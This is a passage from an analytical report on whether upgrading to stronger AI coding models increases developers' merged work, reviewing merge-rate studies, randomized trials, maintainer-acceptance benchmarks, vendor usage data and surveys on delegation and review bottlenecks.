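In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it in 95% of cases, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from any other account. The median time from opening to merging was under half an hour. A merge in these data therefore mostly means that the developer was satisfied with the work.

People with no public connection to a project also merged most of their own pull requests, presumably because GitHub doesn't show private memberships. Hua had expected outside reviewers to judge this work. We can't tell from the data whether a stronger model's code does better with an independent reviewer. Independent reviewers can be much stricter than automated tests, as the maintainers in METR's study were, even though they weren't told which changes came from an AI. Hua acknowledges that the estimates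 are too small if better models mainly improve code in ways that only a second reader would notice.

Automated checks partly address this problem, since they don't depend on the author's opinion. Of the pull requests in the upgrade analysis, 85% ran checks such as tests or builds, and at least one check failed in 19% of those. Switching to a newer model changed the share with a failure by +0.3 percentage points (−1.4 to +2.0). Developers later reversed about 0.3% of merges for both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, but that figure doesn't include faults they fixed in the next pull request instead.

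The measures can also miss time spent before a developer opens a pull request. Suppose a developer spends three hours correcting Opus 4.8's code before opening one, and would have spent one hour with Fable 5. If either pull request would pass its checks and the developer would merge it within minutes, the merge rate, time to merge and failure rate would be the same, although Fable 5 would have saved two hours. The saving could appear only in the number of pull requests, and only if the developer used the spare time to open more.

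Hua estimated the weekly number of pull requests for the upgrades but not for the suspension, because the sampling method made the controls' counts fall throughout the period. The affected developers' counts changed little, from 4.8 pull requests per developer per day before the release to 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

Those averages leave out the three release days, when the same developers opened 9,202 pull requests, or about ten each per day. That was twice their usual rate, but Fable 5 probably didn't cause the increase. People entered the group only by opening a pull request in those days, which selects for people who happened to be busy. The release days also ran from a Tuesday to a Friday, while the other phases include weekends. Only about 14% of the 9,202 pull requests named Fable 5.

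Pull requests also vary greatly in size. Hua compared 1,262 pull requests from 54 developers who had used both models. Those that named Fable 5 changed about 16% more lines than the same developer's other pull requests, with an interval from 9% fewer to 48% more. Fable 5 might therefore have produced noticeably larger changes without affecting the merge count, though more lines don't necessarily mean more useful work.

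### The pull requests nobody could see

From a sample of 1,219 merged Claude Code pull requests, Hua estimated that only about 1% name the model in the description. Developers who leave the name out may work differently from those who include it. In the weeks around the suspension, though, pull requests that named a model had a merge rate within 1.5 percentage points of those with only Claude Code's standard credit, so the two groups were similar on at least that measure. All the pull requests studied come from public projects, and about two-thirds of the affected developers' work was in repositories they owned. The study therefore mostly excludes private code and company teams with mandatory review.

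The gap is a bigger problem for the suspension. Of the 253 affected developers who opened pull requests during it, only 84 opened any that credited Claude, and pull requests crediting Claude made up about 7% of the group's total. Nobody knows which agent, if any, wrote the rest. If some developers used a competitor's model for their hardest tasks and Opus 4.8 only for easy ones, Opus 4.8 would look nearly as good as Fable 5.

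To address this, Hua repeated the analysis on every pull request these developers opened, whichever model they used, and found a difference of 0.5 points (−2.3 to +3.3). But only 14% of those pull requests named Fable 5 in P1 and 2% in P3, or 8% on average. Even if Fable 5 had raised the merge rate by ten points wherever developers used it, the difference would have been about 0.8 points, so the repeat analysis can't rule out a loss.

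### Tasks the older model could already do

Hua thinks the main reason for the result is that developers were already giving agents tasks the older model could do. The very high merge rate before each upgrade fits this explanation, as does an Anthropic survey that Hua cites. The 132 Anthropic engineers and researchers surveyed mostly gave Claude low-stakes tasks that were easy to check, and more than half said they could fully hand over only 0 to 20% of their work. The survey was published in December 2025, before any of the models in the upgrade table were released, so engineers may hand over more now.

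If this explanation is right, a stronger model would add work only when developers give it harder tasks, and Hua found no sign that they did. Compared with developers who stayed on their old model, those who switched wrote descriptions 75 characters shorter (−199 to +49) and named 0.07 fewer files (−0.33 to +0.19). The share of titles marked as new features, rather than fixes or documentation, fell by 0.9 points (−3.6 to +1.8). Developers who used both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 also wrote similar descriptions for the two models on all three measures.

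These are crude measures of difficulty. A one-line fix for a fault that appears once in a thousand runs may be far harder than adding a new page to a website, and its description may be shorter. These measures would probably detect a large shift from small repairs to major new features, but not a developer starting to hand over harder bugs.

Hua also suspects that SWE-Bench Pro represents real work poorly because it ignores skills such as interpreting a vague request or revising code after review. If so, Fable 5 may be no better even at harder work, whereas if developers' tasks are too easy, a buyer would see the difference by giving it harder ones. Merge rates can't show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true.

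Earlier research has found mixed results. Kreitmeir and Raschky, cited by Hua, found that the overall output of experienced developers on GitHub did not change when Italy banned ChatGPT. But Yeverechyahu and colleagues found that contributions to open-source Python projects rose after GitHub upgraded Copilot's model in June 2022, and in Merali's trials each year of model progress cut the time for assigned tasks by about 8%. An 8% time saving would be hard to detect in Hua's weekly counts because their interval includes gains of up to 10%.

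Few responses to the paper have been published. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), which the magazine labels as AI-generated, compares it with research at Microsoft, where developers who adopted coding agents merged more pull requests. The article concludes that the benefit comes from using an agent at all rather than from using a stronger one. That is plausible for routine work, but adopting an agent is a much larger change than moving up one model version, so we would expect the upgrade to have a smaller effect, and the comparison doesn't show that the effect is zero.

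The short time span limits all of these results. Fable 5 was available for three days before the suspension, and the upgrade analysis covers only the first week with each new model. Developers may need more time to discover which new jobs a model can do, and even more to reorganise their work around it.

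## Experiments that compare stronger and weaker models

The developers in Hua's study chose their own tasks, and many may have given Fable 5 work that any recent model could do. Researchers can avoid this by setting the tasks themselves and assigning each person a model at random, so that differences in speed or quality come from the models or from chance. In experiments that did this, people mostly worked faster with better models, but by much less than the models had improved. Few programmers have taken part, and the models they used are long out of date.

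### Ten times the training compute

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, measures model quality by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Unlike benchmark scores, compute has a fixed unit and a true zero, so "ten times as much compute" has a clear meaning. But it is an imperfect measure of quality because companies also learn to train better models with the same compute.

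In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators each translate six short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. They did the first without help, and for the rest Merali randomly gave them one of 13 models or no AI. Three experienced translators graded each translation out of seven, and high grades earned a bonus.

For each tenfold increase in compute, translators took 12.3% less time and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. Their earnings per minute, which reflect both speed and quality, rose by 16.1%. The time saving means they finished 14% more texts per hour, so ten times the compute added roughly 15% to output and doubling it added 4% or 5%.

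Altman's argument about the value of AI holds only if each tenfold increase in resources eventually multiplies value more than tenfold. On these tasks, a tenfold increase multiplied output by about 1.15. But Merali fitted a straight line, which assumes that every tenfold increase has the same effect, so we can't tell whether the effect was growing.

Translators who had taken longer than the median to translate a text without AI saved 21.1% of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, while the faster half saved 4.9%. If programmers are similar, experienced engineers may gain less from a better model than the average engineer does.

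In another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers tasks such as correcting a junior analyst's report or evaluating suppliers' contracts. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. Each person again had one of 13 models or no model, and their pay doubled if their work was graded at least five out of seven.

Task time fell by about 8% for each year later that a model was released, which amounts to 9% more tasks per hour. The published standard error implies a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 15% for the reduction in time. A tenfold increase in compute alone cut task time by about 6%, but this estimate was even less certain, with an interval from 16% less time to 6% more.

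The 8% yearly figure also partly measures the difference between having AI and not having it, because Merali treated people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The grades suggest that this can matter a lot. On analytical tasks, grades rose by about 0.4 points for each year of model progress when the calculation included people without AI, but among people who had AI, they didn't rise with training compute.

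Merali called a task agentic if it needed several steps with outside tools, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Time on these tasks fell by 4.8% a year (interval from 16% less to 8% more), against 10.7% a year on the other tasks (2% to 19% less). After adjustment for people's background, abilities and experience with AI, the yearly falls were nearly the same, at 9.6% and 10.5%, so the study gives little evidence that better models help less with work that involves tools. The models also couldn't use most tools themselves, so people had to carry results between a chat window and a spreadsheet, which a coding agent does without help.

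The results on quality may matter more for programmers. Merali had models do the analytical tasks with no human involved, and graders scored the answers the same way. Each tenfold increase in compute raised the models' grades by about half a point, and the best models averaged more than six out of seven. People working with a model averaged about 4.3 regardless of which model they used. They improved the weak models' drafts and made the strong models' worse.

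An engineer who rewrites most of what an agent produces could lose the benefit of a better model in the same way. However, engineers can run the code and see that it works, which gives them a reason to keep it that the consultants lacked. The percentages from these two trials are therefore a poor forecast for programming. The pattern seems more likely to carry over, with smaller gains for engineers who are already fast or who redo the model's work.

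### Programmers with seven models

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, four-fifths of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many short coding problems as they could. Each worked with no AI or with one of seven models, which either completed code as the programmer typed or answered questions in a chat window.

The table compares the chat models' scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of small programming problems, with how fast people worked.

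| Change of chat model | Gain on HumanEval | Gain in speed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b to CodeLlama-34b | 19% | 22.8% (2.8% to 38.7%) |
| CodeLlama-34b to GPT-3.5 | 85% | 8.3% (−11.2% to +24.6%) |

The first step fits a proportional gain. The second doesn't, since even the top of the interval is less than a third of the gain on the benchmark. People with the newer GPT-4o were no faster than those with GPT-3.5, but that comparison is weaker because Mozannar and colleagues added GPT-4o later and didn't randomise people between it and the other models. No model significantly raised the number of problems people solved, perhaps because each person averaged fewer than four in the time allowed.

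One likely reason for the flattening is that HumanEval gives a model the full problem, whereas the participants had to explain it themselves because the models couldn't see the task description. Complaints about missing context were not significantly less common with GPT-3.5. Today's agents read the project's files, so they need less explanation, and a better model may now help more than it did in 2024.

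The participants were also poor judges of which model helped more. They accepted 5% of the suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% of those from CodeLlama-7b, even though people with the larger model finished sooner. A company that compares models by acceptance rate could therefore pick the less useful one.

Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*, found a gain from a better model outside the laboratory. When GitHub launched Copilot in October 2021, it supported Python but not R, another language for data analysis. They matched 1,187 Python packages with as many R packages and estimated that Copilot raised contributions to the Python packages by 28% to 40%. The gap between the two groups widened after GitHub upgraded Copilot's model in June 2022.

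Most of the increase was in improvements to existing code. Contributions that added new functions rose less, and the gap widened after the upgrade. Yeverechyahu and colleagues think this is because existing code already defines the problem, whereas someone has to decide what a new feature should do. The better model therefore added the most work where the task was already clear.

Some of the rise after June may not be due to the model, because GitHub also opened Copilot to all developers that month after a limited preview, which must have brought in new users. The comparison ends with the release of ChatGPT, which R programmers could also use, so it covers only about half a year of the better model.

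Even so, this result is easy to reconcile with Hua's finding that newer models made no clear difference to merging. In 2022 Copilot failed at much ordinary programming, so an upgrade could help a lot. By 2026 developers were already merging more than nine in ten of their agents' pull requests before they upgraded, so an upgrade could raise that rate only slightly.

### Whether maintainers accept more of it

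METR asked four maintainers from three Python projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests that had passed a benchmark's tests. The pull requests came from five models spanning several generations, so the study also gives a rough view of progress. The maintainers accepted only 68% of another 47 pull requests, which were written by humans and which the projects had already merged. METR therefore reports each model's acceptance rate as a share of that 68%.

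Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest of the five models, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when success meant passing tests, but about eight minutes when it meant approval by maintainers. Both figures are rough because most of the tasks are short and similar in length.

The kind of failure also changed. Maintainers were hardly more likely to accept work from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model before it in the study. But on many tasks where the older model's code had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote working code that maintainers rejected only for its style or quality. Engineers can usually tidy up working code faster than they can repair broken code, so Opus 4 probably saved time that the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

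People disagree about whether acceptance has risen since then. The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* argues that it hasn't risen since early 2025. The post compares three descriptions of the trend by their squared error in predicting each data point from the others.

| Description of merge rates | Error (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.0129 |
| One step up in late 2024, then flat | 0.0117 |
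| No change at all | 0.0100 |

Five models are too few for the test to support the conclusion. When the first or last model is left out, a rising line fitted to the other four predicts the missing point badly if the data are noisy. A constant can therefore predict better even if merge rates are rising. The constant also predicted better than the step up in late 2024 that the blogger sees in the same data, so the test apparently can't detect a change of that size.

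Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Are LLMs not getting better?* also objected that its five models mix flagships with cheaper ones and stop before Opus 4.5 and 4.6, where many developers noticed a jump. Another commenter partly agreed with the blogger, saying that the underlying models improve only in occasional jumps while the harnesses get steadily better.

METR's own checks also show a lack of data. When METR included only models that led the field at release, acceptance rose 4.1 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, compared with 9.6 across all five models. The standard error was 12.1, so this isn't evidence either way. Acceptance seemed to rise faster than test scores in scikit-learn, one of the three projects, but much more slowly in the other two.

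Task size probably matters more than the choice of trend line. The human fixes in the March study changed about 17 lines on average. METR's *Research Update* (2025) covered issues whose human fixes averaged more than 500 lines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts, but METR's staff read 15 of the pull requests and found none ready to merge.

A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, tests current models against a similar standard. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, open-source maintainers wrote the criteria for each task, including the faults that would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of those faults scores zero. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists correct behaviour, damage to existing features, and whether the code follows the project's conventions among the criteria.

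Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter grading than version 1.1. The maintainers' own solutions change 89% more lines and 67% more files.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |
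| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |

Opus 5.5 scored 9% more than SWE-2 on the old version and 90% more on the new one. This supports the view that stronger models have a larger advantage on bigger jobs. Some of the change could instead come from companies tuning their models on tasks like those in version 1.1. Cognition makes SWE-2, so bias towards its own product doesn't explain why SWE-2 came last.

Every model scores below 50% on the new version. But the scores are weighted averages over many criteria, so they don't measure the share of changes a maintainer would accept.

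### A rising tide

If stronger models pull ahead on longer jobs, it matters how fast success rates fall as jobs get longer. They fall steeply in METR's software tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found a much gentler decline across the wider economy.

Mertens and colleagues took text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations, had more than 40 models do them, and asked people with experience of each job to grade the results. The graders mainly judged whether a manager would accept the work without edits as at least minimally sufficient. The researchers estimated from more than 17,000 grades that making a task ten times longer lowers a model's chance of success by only about 7.6 percentage points. They call this pattern a rising tide, in contrast to a crashing wave, in which models suddenly become good at tasks they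 used to fail.

The difference changes who gains from a better model. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, the leading models' success rate rose from about 50% in spring 2024 to about 65% in summer 2025. The table applies a gain of that size to both kinds of curve. On the steep curve, the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, which is close to what METR measured.

| Length of task | Steep curve | Gentle curve |
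|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 91% to 95% (4% more successes) | 58% to 72% (24% more) |
| 4 hours | 50% to 65% (30% more) | 50% to 65% (30% more) |
| 40 hours | 9% to 16% (72% more) | 42% to 58% (36% more) |

Engineers with long tasks gain the most from stronger models if the curve is steep, but those with short tasks also gain a good deal if it is gentle. Short tasks would then still have room for improvement, which weakens both the argument that weaker models are good enough and the claim that the strongest models help mainly on long tasks.

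Mertens and colleagues also found that newer models beat older ones by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Larger models beat smaller ones mostly on short tasks, whereas the compounding argument implies they should do so mostly on long ones. A buyer who needs an agent for long tasks might therefore gain more by waiting for the next generation than by paying for the largest current model.

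The gentle slope may not apply to software. Estimates for separate groups of occupations ranged from no clear decline in success to a fall of about 23 points for a tenfold increase in task length. Mertens and colleagues suggest that success should fall faster when each step of a task depends on the previous ones, as it often does in programming. Graders may also miss mistakes in a long document, while a failing test would expose them in a long program. The steep curve is still the safer guess for coding, though the top models differ less on FrontierCode's larger tasks than that curve would predict.

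### A game with a future model

METR also tried to estimate the gain from models that didn't yet exist. In early 2026 Thomas Kwa, who helped develop its time-horizon measure, ran a two-hour tabletop exercise. Three colleagues played themselves, working on their real projects, but imagined they had AI with a time horizon of about 200 hours. The best models available then had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and METR expected models to reach 200 hours 12 to 18 months later.

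Each turn covered half a working day. The players wrote down hour by hour what they and their agents were doing, and Kwa decided how well the agents did on tasks without a clear test of success. They got through two simulated days. Most of those present guessed they had done one to two weeks of work, or three to five times as much as with the existing models.

To turn the guess into a gain per doubling, Kwa assumed that output grows as a fixed power of the time horizon:

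output ratio = (horizon ratio)ᵉ

Tripling output with a horizon 17 times as long gives an exponent e of log 3 / log 17, or 0.39. Each doubling of the horizon then raises output by 31% (2^0.39 ≈ 1.31). The same calculation gives a lower figure, 12%, for METR's survey of technical workers.

| Source | Horizon | Output | Exponent | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, low guess | 17 times | 3 times | 0.39 | 31% |
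| Game, high guess | 17 times | 5 times | 0.57 | 48% |
| METR's survey, March 2025 to March 2026 | About 14 times | 1.54 times | 0.16 | 12% |

All three exponents are well below one, so none implies a proportional gain. The game is very weak evidence for their exact values, because the players produced no work and were guessing about a tool they had never used. METR's 2025 trial showed that developers can be badly wrong even about how much AI has just helped them on real tasks. Three people from one research organisation also can't represent software teams in general, and a problem that takes a day to discover won't come up in a ten-minute turn. Kwa warns that the players may have been too optimistic and puts more weight on what they ran into than on the number.

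The players' experience also casts doubt on the formula. Agents carried out ideas as soon as the players had them, so the players spent their time understanding results and checking work. On the second day, one player was fully occupied with following what the other two players' agents had built. Kwa then sketched a future METR paper that would take about 42 days from start to finish but would include only about eight hours of work by agents, not counting the time to run experiments.

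On that schedule, a model with twice the horizon could save only a few hours out of six weeks, far less than 31%. A fixed exponent would therefore overstate the gain as models improve, unless researchers ran several projects at once, which Kwa expects they would. Another player, Tom Cunningham, thought agents could also shorten the wait by predicting reviewers' comments before anyone sent out a draft.

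The gains imagined in the game are still far larger than those measured in the experiments. In Merali's second trial, a year of model progress added about 9% to output, while the players imagined a gain of three to five times from 12 to 18 months of progress. Optimism probably explains some of the gap, and agents that work unattended probably explain some more. Merali's participants also had to do the tasks they were given, whichever model they had, while Kwa's players could choose their work. They could try several ideas at once, including ones they would normally have dropped, and leave agents with long jobs overnight.

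## Whether developers give stronger models harder work

Engineers, like Kwa's players, can change what they work on. A better model can save them some corrections and retries on tasks the old model could already finish, but it can add much more only if they give it tasks the old model would have failed.

Suppose an engineer gives an agent 20 small tasks a week and the old model finishes 19. Even a model that never failed would finish only one more, a gain of 5%. But if the engineer also gives the new model four big jobs, each worth three small tasks, and the agent finishes all the small tasks and three of the big jobs, the week's output is worth 29 small tasks instead of 19, a gain of 53%. The share of tasks finished rises only from 95% to 96%, so almost all of the gain would not show up in a study of merge rates.

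Most of the evidence on whether developers give stronger models harder work comes from the companies that sell AI coding tools, because researchers need to see what developers ask the tools to do.

### Cursor's study of 500 companies

Cursor worked with Suproteem Sarkar, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, to study whether better models lead developers to do more of their usual work or attempt work that had been out of reach. They studied developers at 500 companies that used Cursor between July 2025 and March 2026, a period that includes the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Melas-Kyriazi reports in *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* that average weekly messages per user rose 44%, with low-complexity messages up 22% and high-complexity messages up 68%.

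Developers first sent the better models more requests of the kind they already made, and began sending more complex ones after four to six weeks. Most of the growth in complex messages came in the last six weeks of the study. The researchers suspect that developers needed time to discover what the models could do, and that companies needed time to rearrange their work.

Melas-Kyriazi doesn't explain how the researchers told complex messages from simple ones. A complex message could be one that concerns many files, one that would take a person a long time, or one that an older model would have got wrong. Only the last definition picks out work that needs a stronger model. The shift was also smaller than the growth rates of 68% for complex messages and 22% for simple ones suggest. If every message counted as one or the other, the rates imply that complex messages rose from about 48% of the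 total to about 56%.

Growth also varied by type of task. Messages about documentation rose 62%, architecture 52%, code review 51% and learning 50%, but messages about the look of a user interface rose only 15%. Melas-Kyriazi's explanation is that agents write more code, so developers have more to document, understand and review. If so, some of the extra messages are for upkeep of the extra code, and a team that sends them isn't necessarily getting more useful work done.

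The number of messages developers send is a poor measure of output, because a developer who has to correct an agent five times sends more messages than one whose agent succeeds on the first try. An earlier study by Sarkar counted finished work instead. Schulz reports in *The productivity impact of coding agents* that companies merged 39% more pull requests after Cursor made its agent the default. Melas-Kyriazi gives no such figure for the better models.

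The study also has no comparison group of developers without the new models, so the growth could partly come from changes to Cursor's product or from people getting used to agents. Cursor earns more when customers use more AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

The length of the lag is uncertain. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out between late November and mid-December 2025, so developers' first weeks with them overlapped with the Christmas holidays, when few teams start ambitious projects. The last six weeks of the study began in late January or February, around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Some of the growth in those weeks may be a quick response to that model, which would make the true lag shorter.

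### The lag and the one-week window

Hua found no sign that developers gave stronger models harder work, but looked at only one week after each upgrade and at most two weeks at a time with Fable 5. If Cursor's lag is typical, that was too early to see a change.

The lag would also distort the "before" week. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so each of the first three was the newest Opus for six to nine weeks. If developers took four to six weeks to find harder jobs for a model, they would have been doing those jobs just before the next release, and Hua's comparison would include them in the older model's output. Output could then grow between releases without any before-and-after comparison showing an increase. A study would have to follow the same developers across several releases to detect that growth.

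In Hua's data, the share of pull requests that developers opened in their own repositories rose quickly after they switched models, from 64.3% to 74.5%. Perhaps they tried a new model on personal projects before trusting it with other people's, which would be consistent with a delay, but Hua doesn't test this.

Even with the lag, Cursor's developers supposedly sent more requests of the old kind from the start, which should have produced more pull requests in the first week. Hua estimates that developers who switched opened 2.7% more pull requests than those who didn't, with an interval from 6.7% fewer to 13% more. Either the extra requests led to little extra code, or the gain was too small for Hua to detect. The lag also doesn't show that the harder work succeeds once developers attempt it. The studies cover different tools, and Cursor's estimate rests on one cluster of releases.

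### What people ask agents to do

Benchmarks mostly test one kind of request. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), all JetBrains employees, studied 4,782 agent sessions from users of the company's code editors. They used a language model to sort roughly 14,000 user messages into 16 types.

| Type of request | SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Messages in JetBrains sessions |
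|---|---|---|
| New feature | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fix | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Both together | 93.8% | 44.8% |

The remaining messages asked the agent to plan a change, review code, run commands or tidy up code without changing what it does. In sessions with at least three messages, 9.7% were general programming questions and 6.1% asked how the project's own code worked.

Suppose a new model completes 16% more features and fixes, as Fable 5 did compared with Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, but is no better at anything else. The overall gain would be about 7% if every message were equally valuable. But a request for a feature may start hours of work, while a question about it may take a minute, so 44.8% probably understates how much of the work is writing code. Better models may also answer questions better. When Slinko and colleagues added questions about the code to SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the accuracy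 of four models ranged from 69.8% for the small GPT-5.4 Mini to 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

The labels are rough. Three classifier models agreed on about 76% of them in a test of 100 sessions, and the researchers had no human labels to check them against. The mix of requests also differs between tools. In two of three public collections of sessions, running commands was among the most common requests. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single mix is realistic for everyone. They don't compare users of stronger and weaker models or follow users over time, so their data provide a baseline but can't show whether developers shift towards harder work.

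People seem to choose stronger models for some kinds of work. Anthropic (2026) examined a week of use in February, when Opus was its strongest class of model. Paying users of its Claude website used Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Opus use also increased with the average US wage of people who do the task. For every extra $10 an hour, the share of conversations using Opus was 1.5 percentage points higher on the website and 2.8 points higher among developers who connect their own software to Claude.

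Users only weakly matched stronger models to higher-paid work. On the website, a task from a $70-an-hour job was about six percentage points more likely to go to Opus than one from a $30-an-hour job. Wages are also a rough measure of difficulty, since a software developer's tasks include both renaming a variable and redesigning a database. Opus handled 51% of use by paying customers, so many of them seem to have used it for everything, whether or not the task needed it.

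The same report gives some evidence of a learning delay. Users who had joined at least six months earlier succeeded about three percentage points more often than newer users on the same kinds of task, and their tasks required more education. But Claude judged whether each conversation had succeeded, and people who get poor results may stop using it before six months.

### How much people think they can hand over

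In the Anthropic staff survey that Hua cites, more than half of the respondents said they could fully delegate only 0–20% of their work. They had early access to strong models and good reason to use them, so there still seems to be a lot of harder work that a better model could take over.

The answer about current work may be imprecise. In Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the question about how much work staff expected to delegate a year later has five answer bands, the lowest of which is 0–20%. If the question about current work used the same bands, an engineer who went from delegating 3% of their work to 18% would have given the same answer both times. "Fully delegate" is also a strict standard, because it excludes any task whose result the engineer still checks closely.

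A later Anthropic survey covered about 9,700 Claude users in many kinds of work. According to The Decoder's *Half of Claude users say AI can already handle half their work*, about 33% thought AI could handle 30–60% of their tasks, 14% thought 60–90%, and 4% thought it could do their entire job. The headline is generous, since only 18% chose a range entirely above half. We can't treat the difference from the staff survey as a trend, because these users estimated what AI could handle, not what they could hand over completely. If they are right, many may have work that a current model could do but that they haven't given it.

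### Bigger requests and bigger days

OpenAI's usage data show a much steeper change than Cursor's. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) used a model to estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request sent to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. For requests estimated at an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

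People who send more requests are more likely to include a big one, even if the mix stays the same. If each request has a probability p of being that big, and a user sends n of them in a month, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Users would have to send about 14 times as many requests for volume alone to raise the eight-hour figure from 2.1% to 25.6%. That seems unlikely, so people probably started asking for bigger jobs. Less than a threefold rise in volume would produce the increase in the one-hour figure, so heavier use could explain all of it. This calculation wrongly assumes that all users are alike.

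The estimates come from a 0.1% sample of personal accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. Codex may also have failed at some tasks, so a request for a day's work doesn't mean that the work got done. Because the models improved while people gained experience with agents, Johnston and colleagues can't say how much each contributed to the change.

Epoch AI looked at finished changes instead of requests. It used three models to estimate how long an experienced engineer working without AI would take to reproduce each merged pull request in OpenAI's public Codex repository, then added up the estimates for each of 41 core contributors by day.

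| Quarter | Contributor-days | Worth 12 hours or more | Worth 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch highlights the rise from 2.0% to 8.2%, but the 2.0% represents only two days. It is clearer that little changed during the second half of 2025 and that very productive days became far more common in 2026. Complex messages at Cursor and big requests on Codex grew at roughly the same time.

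Epoch treats the hours as an upper limit on the time AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. For the typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was also 2.5 times the lowest, so a day's output estimated at 24 hours of work might represent only about ten. This uncertainty about scale matters less for the trend, unless agents now write longer code for the same job, which would inflate the later estimates.

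More importantly for the question of difficulty, a 24-hour day of agent work can consist of many small changes. Running several agents at once is normal at OpenAI, where staff have no limit on their use of AI. Johnston and colleagues found that only 10.7% of Codex users there never ran two agents at once during a week in June, compared with about two-thirds of users at other organisations. Epoch's figures are therefore better evidence of more work per engineer than of harder work, and they come from a company where people use agents far more than almost anyone else.

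Cursor also reports that the median pull request among its users has more than doubled in size since the first week of January 2026. But size is a weak guide to difficulty, and Cursor's data on agents that run on its servers are more informative. In June, about a third of conversations with a single user message led to a pull request, and developers merged 67% of those pull requests. More than four in five conversations with 12 or more messages led to a pull request, but developers merged only 59% of them. The long conversations were thus about twice as likely as the single-message ones to end in merged code, partly because people give up early on conversations that are going badly.

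### New to the developer, routine for the model

Many developers say that AI has widened the range of work they do. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) analysed 331 answers from Microsoft developers who were asked in August whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. In 45% of the answers, developers described doing familiar work faster. In 36.9%, they described work that had been out of reach or not worth the effort, and in 12.4%, they described new work created by AI, such as directing agents.

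Even the 36.9% doesn't translate into demand for stronger models. Many of these developers had taken on work in a neighbouring speciality. For example, one who had always worked on servers could now build a whole feature, including the part users see. That work was hard because the developer lacked a skill, but simple web pages are routine for most coding models, so a good-enough model could supply that skill.

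Other answers described jobs that nobody had found time for. One developer spent an hour using AI to automate tedious web page updates that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Automating them without AI would have taken about 30 hours, which wasn't worth it, so the pages would have stayed out of date. The updates were useful, but their value must be well below 80 hours of an engineer's time, or someone would have done them already.

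Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers what AI had made possible, which invites positive answers. Of the developers they invited, 8.9% responded. They also compared having AI with not having it, so the answers can't show whether the latest model made the difference.

Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, found that AI coding tools were not moving engineers from routine coding to higher-level work, and seemed instead to increase demand for code. This conflicts with the idea that developers quickly turn the time they save into more strategic work. It is still consistent with the evidence that requests are getting bigger, because an engineer can ask an agent for harder code without taking on more design or planning.

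## How review and release limit the gains

Engineers are giving agents bigger jobs, but according to the third view in the dispute, the people who review and release the code now limit how much software gets finished, so finished software increases far less than code does.

O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* argues that product decisions, design reviews, quality checks, compliance and release processes have always slowed software down more than coding has. It cites data on 28 million runs of CircleCI's automated checks. Developers were very active on feature branches, the separate copies in which they prepare changes, but activity on the main versions of their projects was flat or falling. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slows her team down any more, but that verification, code review and security do. Her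 team works with some of the strongest coding models in the world. If she is right, a model that writes code even better would help them little.

### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how far the extra code gets toward release. They followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents or autonomous agents. They matched each one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because someone who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have used it privately. The table gives the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

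| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents add | Autonomous agents add | Output with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
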